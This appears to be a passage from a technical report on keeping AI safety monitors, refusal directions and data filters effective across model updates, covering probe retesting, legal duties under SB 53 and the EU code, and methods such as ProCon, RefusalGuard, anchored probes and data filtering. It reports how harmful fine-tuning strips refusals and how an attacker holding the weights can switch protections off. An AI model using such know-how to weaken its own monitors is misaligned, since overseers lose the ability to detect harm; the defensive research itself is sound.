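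Tests that have to prove a probe safe need a correction for the number of updates rather than the number of tests in each update. If the operator deploys an update only when all 66 tests pass, a particular broken probe gets through at most 5% of the time, however many other probes there are. But errors can build up over the year. If 15 updates each have one broken probe, the chance that at least one gets through could reach 54%. To lower that chance to 5%, each test would have to run 568 benign prompts without an alarm instead of 299. Gao also warns that the guarantee for one threshold doesn't extend to a series of redeployments.

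If an operator keeps refitting a probe until it passes, a bad recipe gets several chances to pass by luck. If the test prompts also stay the same, the operator gradually fits the probe to them. Using new prompts for the final test avoids this.

The costs depend mainly on whether old labels remain valid. With 320 harmful prompts for each of 60 detection tests and 9,500 shared benign prompts, the operator needs 28,700 prompts. If each prompt is 100 tokens long, an 8-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes per run to process them all, and the GPU time for a year of updates costs roughly $1.50. Labeling the prompts at 50 cents each costs $14,350, which the operator pays only once if the labels stay valid. But if the labels describe the model's own behavior, such as whether it lied, the operator has to collect them again after each update, at a cost of about $215,000 a year.

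### What a formula saves

A closed-form tool involves no training, so there is no convergence to check. For LEACE, an auditor can multiply the projection by the covariance between the activations and the label and confirm that the result is zero. Logistic regression is almost as easy to check, because a gradient near zero shows that the algorithm has reached the single best solution.

Recomputing the formula doesn't show whether the data still represent the harm. If an operator recomputes a cyberattack direction from prompts written two years ago, the result is exactly right for those prompts but may miss a technique that attackers invented last month. The formula's guarantee also doesn't cover wrong labels or prompts in another language. Anthropic needed more detailed rules and new examples to revise Fable 5's biology filter, and no formula could have supplied them.

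Tools that engineers train through the model need extra checks:

- The results on held-out prompts should have leveled off before training ends.
- Ordinary ability needs testing, because training can damage skills that the training examples don't cover.
- If the tool changes the model's weights, the operator has to recheck every other tool that reads that model's activations.
- Several runs with different random seeds show whether the recipe works reliably.

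Three successful runs are weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. A recipe that fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% takes 29 successes in a row, or almost ten hours of GPU time at 20 minutes per run. Most operators will do better to test the run they plan to deploy on the full set of prompts, and to use a few extra seeds only to check for instability. If they pick the best of several runs, they need fresh prompts to measure how good it is.

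### Legal duties when a model changes

California and the European Union tie some duties to changes in a model, but neither sets an error rate for a probe or a filter.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Before or when deploying a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

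SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it decides when a modification is big enough to need a new report. A developer could write a framework under which a small fine-tune needs no report even if the fine-tune moves an alarm threshold. But large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises to recheck its filters after every update is legally required to do so. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

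The legislature doesn't appear to have amended these rules in 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a law enacted on September 9 adds a chapter to a different code. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems. A companion law creates a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits from then on. More rules may follow, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports that the governor told state agencies on September 18 to develop safety regulations for AI.

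The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models have to explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable, and they have to update the report if a change materially undermines that explanation. Further training after the main training run, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer can all count as such changes. Before releasing a deliberate change of this kind, the developer has to complete both the updated report and a full risk assessment, but can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

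Developers also have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. There are exceptions, for instance if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. Developers must give the EU's AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, which they can automate, at trigger points they define, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

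In September 2026, the European Commission's official page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, still showed the July 2025 version and mentioned no amendment. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code comes closer than SB 53 to covering a stale probe. It requires developers to reassess their whole safety framework if they have reason to believe the framework is no longer adequate. One of its examples is a safeguard that has become materially less effective, to the point that a model's risks have changed. An update that halves a probe's detection rate could meet that description. A developer that doesn't measure detection after each update may never find out that it has to reassess its framework.

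## Safeguards designed to survive updates

Recomputing a safety tool works only if someone notices each update and has access to the new model. Developers can instead try to build safeguards that last. They can limit what later training changes, give probes inputs that vary less between models, or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Holding the refusal direction in place

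*Anchoring Refusal Direction* describes a method called ProCon, which adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. Before training, the developer computes the refusal direction r at each layer, scales it to length 1, and records how far along r each token of the training answers lies. The training loss is then

loss = cross-entropy + α Σ |r · x_now − r · x_start|

where the sum covers all layers and answer tokens. Suppose r is (1, 0) and training moves a token's activation from (2.5, 4) to (2.1, 6). The penalty is 0.4α, because the first number has changed by 0.4. The change in the second number costs nothing, so the model can still use it to learn the task.

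The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. A mild penalty throughout training (α of 0.1 or 0.2) helped unevenly, while a strong one (1 or 2) prevented more attacks but made the models improve less on the task. Because the refusal direction moves most in the first epoch, they also tried a strong penalty during a warm-up stage, then trained normally. The last version adds 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

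| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up, plus safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

On 500 reasoning problems, all the penalized versions in the table scored within one point of ordinary fine-tuning. However, much of the drop in attack success comes from the safety examples. Adding them to Llama 2's training without any penalty cut attack success to 35.3%. The other two models have no control with safety examples but no penalty, so the examples alone might explain most of the improvement in Llama 3.

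The warm-up also adds to the usual ten epochs of training, by about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, or half as many with the safety examples. The best version, which uses those examples, therefore takes 20% to 80% more training at every update.

The penalty might also help frozen probes. A linear probe with weights r gives the score r · x, before any constant is added, so keeping r · x steady also keeps that probe's scores steady on the training text. If the effect extended to an operator's benign prompts, alarm thresholds would shift less too. The experiments did not test this, since they measured only the model's answers and the direction itself.

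### Protecting a wider refusal region

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect several refusal directions at once. They start from earlier evidence that refusal depends on a cone, which consists of all the combinations of a few directions with weights of zero or more. Their method freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations at chosen layers, using

loss = task loss + λ‖P(x′ − x)‖²

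where x is an activation before the edit, x′ is the same activation after it, and P projects onto the space that the cone's directions span. An edit outside that space adds nothing to the penalty.

The drift score compares the cone's space, recomputed during training, with the original one. It is 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the two spaces. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score reached 0.31 without the penalty, which corresponds to about 46 degrees, and 0.11 with λ at 0.1, or about 27 degrees.

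| λ | Drift | Attack success | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

Attack success was 7% before training, so the strongest penalty prevented any measured loss of safety, but it lowered task performance by about three points. Every row uses the same kind of edit, so the difference must come from the penalty.

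Comparisons with LoRA show the penalty's effect less clearly, because LoRA lacks the penalty and also changes the weights. After the model was trained on harmless medical questions, 33% to 38% of attacks succeeded with LoRA and 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on medical questions was 79.2% with LoRA and 77.5% with RefusalGuard. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained the model on ten harmful examples, 69% to 75% of attacks succeeded with LoRA and at most 2% with RefusalGuard, but RefusalGuard scored 6.5 to 9 points lower on three ordinary benchmarks.

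Freezing the weights also makes the model easier to monitor. Activations before the first edited layer stay exactly the same for the same text, so a probe that reads them needs no refitting. Restricting LoRA to later layers would have the same benefit.

Both methods work only if the person training the model uses them. When the researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into Llama 2's training data, attacks succeeded 15.2% of the time with the full ProCon method and 67.1% of the time without it. That test matches the situation of a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data and controls the training code. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants a harmful model can turn the protection off by setting α or λ to zero.

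### Probes that read angles instead of coordinates

An ordinary probe reads an activation's coordinates, which can change whenever the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, give the probe a list of angles instead. They choose 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, run them through the model and store their activations. For each new input, they compute its angle to every anchor:

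angle = arccos[(x · a) / (‖x‖ ‖a‖)]

where x is the input's activation and a is the anchor's. Suppose two anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt lies at (3, 4). The angles are 53 and 37 degrees. If a new model rotates all three activations by 30 degrees and doubles their length, their coordinates change but the angles don't. Adding the same vector to every activation does change the angles, because they are measured from zero.

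A local anchored probe uses the activations at one layer. A global one joins the activations from many layers into one long vector. Either way, the probe receives one number per anchor, so engineers can apply it to a model with a different number of layers or longer activations. The new model only has to process the anchors once, with no new labels.

In tests on six models, global anchored probes detected unsafe responses with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two datasets when used on the model they came from, and 0.864 and 0.836 when used on other models. Bakker and Louizos had first tested each probe on several labeled models and chosen the one that transferred best, so the method saves labels on the new model but requires many labels in advance.

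Transfer can also fail almost completely. A transferred probe that predicts whether a model will solve a math problem had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. An operator without labeled examples from GPT-OSS-20B could not have measured this failure.

To test the effect of model updates, one study trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows how much AUROC the frozen probes lost.

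| Model | Update | Examples | Standard probe | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | QLoRA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.042 | 0.074 |
| 3B | QLoRA | 512 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.071 |
| 3B | LoRA | 256 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.068 |
| 3B | LoRA | 512 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 256 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 512 | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| 7B | LoRA | 256 | 0.081 | 0.003 | 0.130 |
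| 7B | LoRA | 512 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.065 |

The standard probes lost far more AUROC than the median of 0.005 that Duan found on the same dataset, so XSTest probes aren't stable under every adapter. Global anchored probes held up best in every row. On the 3B model, though, they started at an AUROC of 0.993, and this close to 1, a small drop can reflect a large loss of separation between safe and unsafe prompts. Under the Gaussian formula, their average drop of 0.036 means they lost about 30% of that separation.

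The global probes' advantage probably doesn't come mainly from using angles. The local probes also use angles, yet on the 7B model they lost more than the standard probes after all four updates. The global probe reads six layers at once, while the other two columns show averages over six single-layer probes. A standard probe that reads all six layers would show how much the angles contribute, but the update tests didn't include one.

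In these tests, Bakker and Louizos also kept the anchor activations from the original model, so a rotation of the new activations would change their angles to the anchors. Running the anchors through the updated model gave mixed results. It roughly halved the local probes' losses on the 7B model, but on the 3B model it raised the global probes' losses after 512 examples from 0.033 to 0.058 with QLoRA and from 0.036 to 0.065 with LoRA. Keeping the old anchor activations is the better default for a fine-tune of the same model.

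The update tests also measured only AUROC, so an operator would still need to recount false alarms on benign prompts.

A global anchored probe takes more computation than a linear probe. Joining all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B gives a vector of 131,072 numbers, and comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations. A linear probe on one layer takes about 8,000. The anchored probe still adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

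Operators who have kept valid labeled prompts gain little from anchors, because they can refit an ordinary probe. Anchors are more useful when the labels depend on the model's own behavior, as with a probe that detects unsafe responses.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also remove hazardous documents from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without documents related to biological threats. They measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones, and dropped any question that other models could answer from the multiple-choice options alone.

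The filter has two stages. A program looks for words on a blocklist, and any document with at least two of them goes to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. The stricter version uses only the word search, and it removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The model's general abilities didn't measurably decline.

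O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the threat questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that trains LoRA adapters to scramble a model's activations on harmful text. For an operator who makes routine updates, the Wikipedia result matters more than resistance to attack.

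The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour, so the cost of computing would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The dataset they used and its related tests cost their creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on the threat questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. Because ordinary fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, an operator who relies on this defense against supplied passages has to test it after each update and perhaps train it again.

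Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data, and they weren't consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. A model needs few specific facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, so it can learn such behavior from many sources.

### Finer filters and active suppression

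In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, and token filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Models trained with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, so filtering need not interfere with refusal training.

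*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines document filtering with active suppression during training, unlike RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that were filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

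| Model size | Document filtering | RMU after filtering | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression had little effect on how well the models predicted general text, and it made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since training that model on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute at 400 trillion operations per second.

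The two studies measure different things, so these counts don't necessarily mean that filtering is far weaker than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* suggest. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, which takes few examples, whereas the threat questions test specific facts. The unfiltered models in Glarou and Jaggi's study are also small, so a filtered model needs to improve less to match them. On medical questions, the suppressed 1.03-billion-parameter model still did worse than the filtered one after about 16 million tokens, though by then it was no worse than the token-filtered one.

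Developers of biological models already use filtering. The training data for Evo 2, which models genomes, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its dual-use capabilities.

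### Who does the work and who can repair a failure

| Strategy | Who must cooperate | One-time cost | Cost at every update | Repair after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a probe | Whoever hosts the model | Labeled prompts | A forward pass, a refit and tests | Try another step on the repair ladder |
| Penalized training | Whoever fine-tunes the model | Refusal directions from the original model | The penalty, any extra epochs and tests | Train again or add another safeguard |
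| Anchored probe | Whoever hosts the model | Labeled prompts and anchors | Tests, plus one pass over the anchors for a new model | Refit with labels |
| Filtered data | The original developer | Filtering and pretraining | Tests, plus filtering of any new training data | Pretrain again or add another safeguard |

Cooperation matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't refit a probe or reset a threshold on someone else's copy. The developer can publish the labeled prompts and the fitting code with the weights, so a company that fine-tunes the model can recompute the tools itself. Publishing them also shows attackers what the tools look for, so the developer may want to hold back some test prompts. A user who wants the model to do harm will remove the probe and train without a penalty. Filtering is the only one of the four strategies that still hinders that user.

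Filtering is also the hardest safeguard to repair. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defenses for open-weight models but notes that researchers haven't established which training content produces which capabilities. A developer may therefore discover only after release that the filter missed something. Retraining one of the *Deep Ignorance* models would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, or $47,000, and current frontier models are far larger. The new version also wouldn't replace copies people had already downloaded.

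Companies that keep their weights private have more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they could train a model without the hazardous material and store that material in a separate database, which the model can search only for trusted users. If a company later found a dangerous document in the wrong place, it could change who can access that document without retraining the model.
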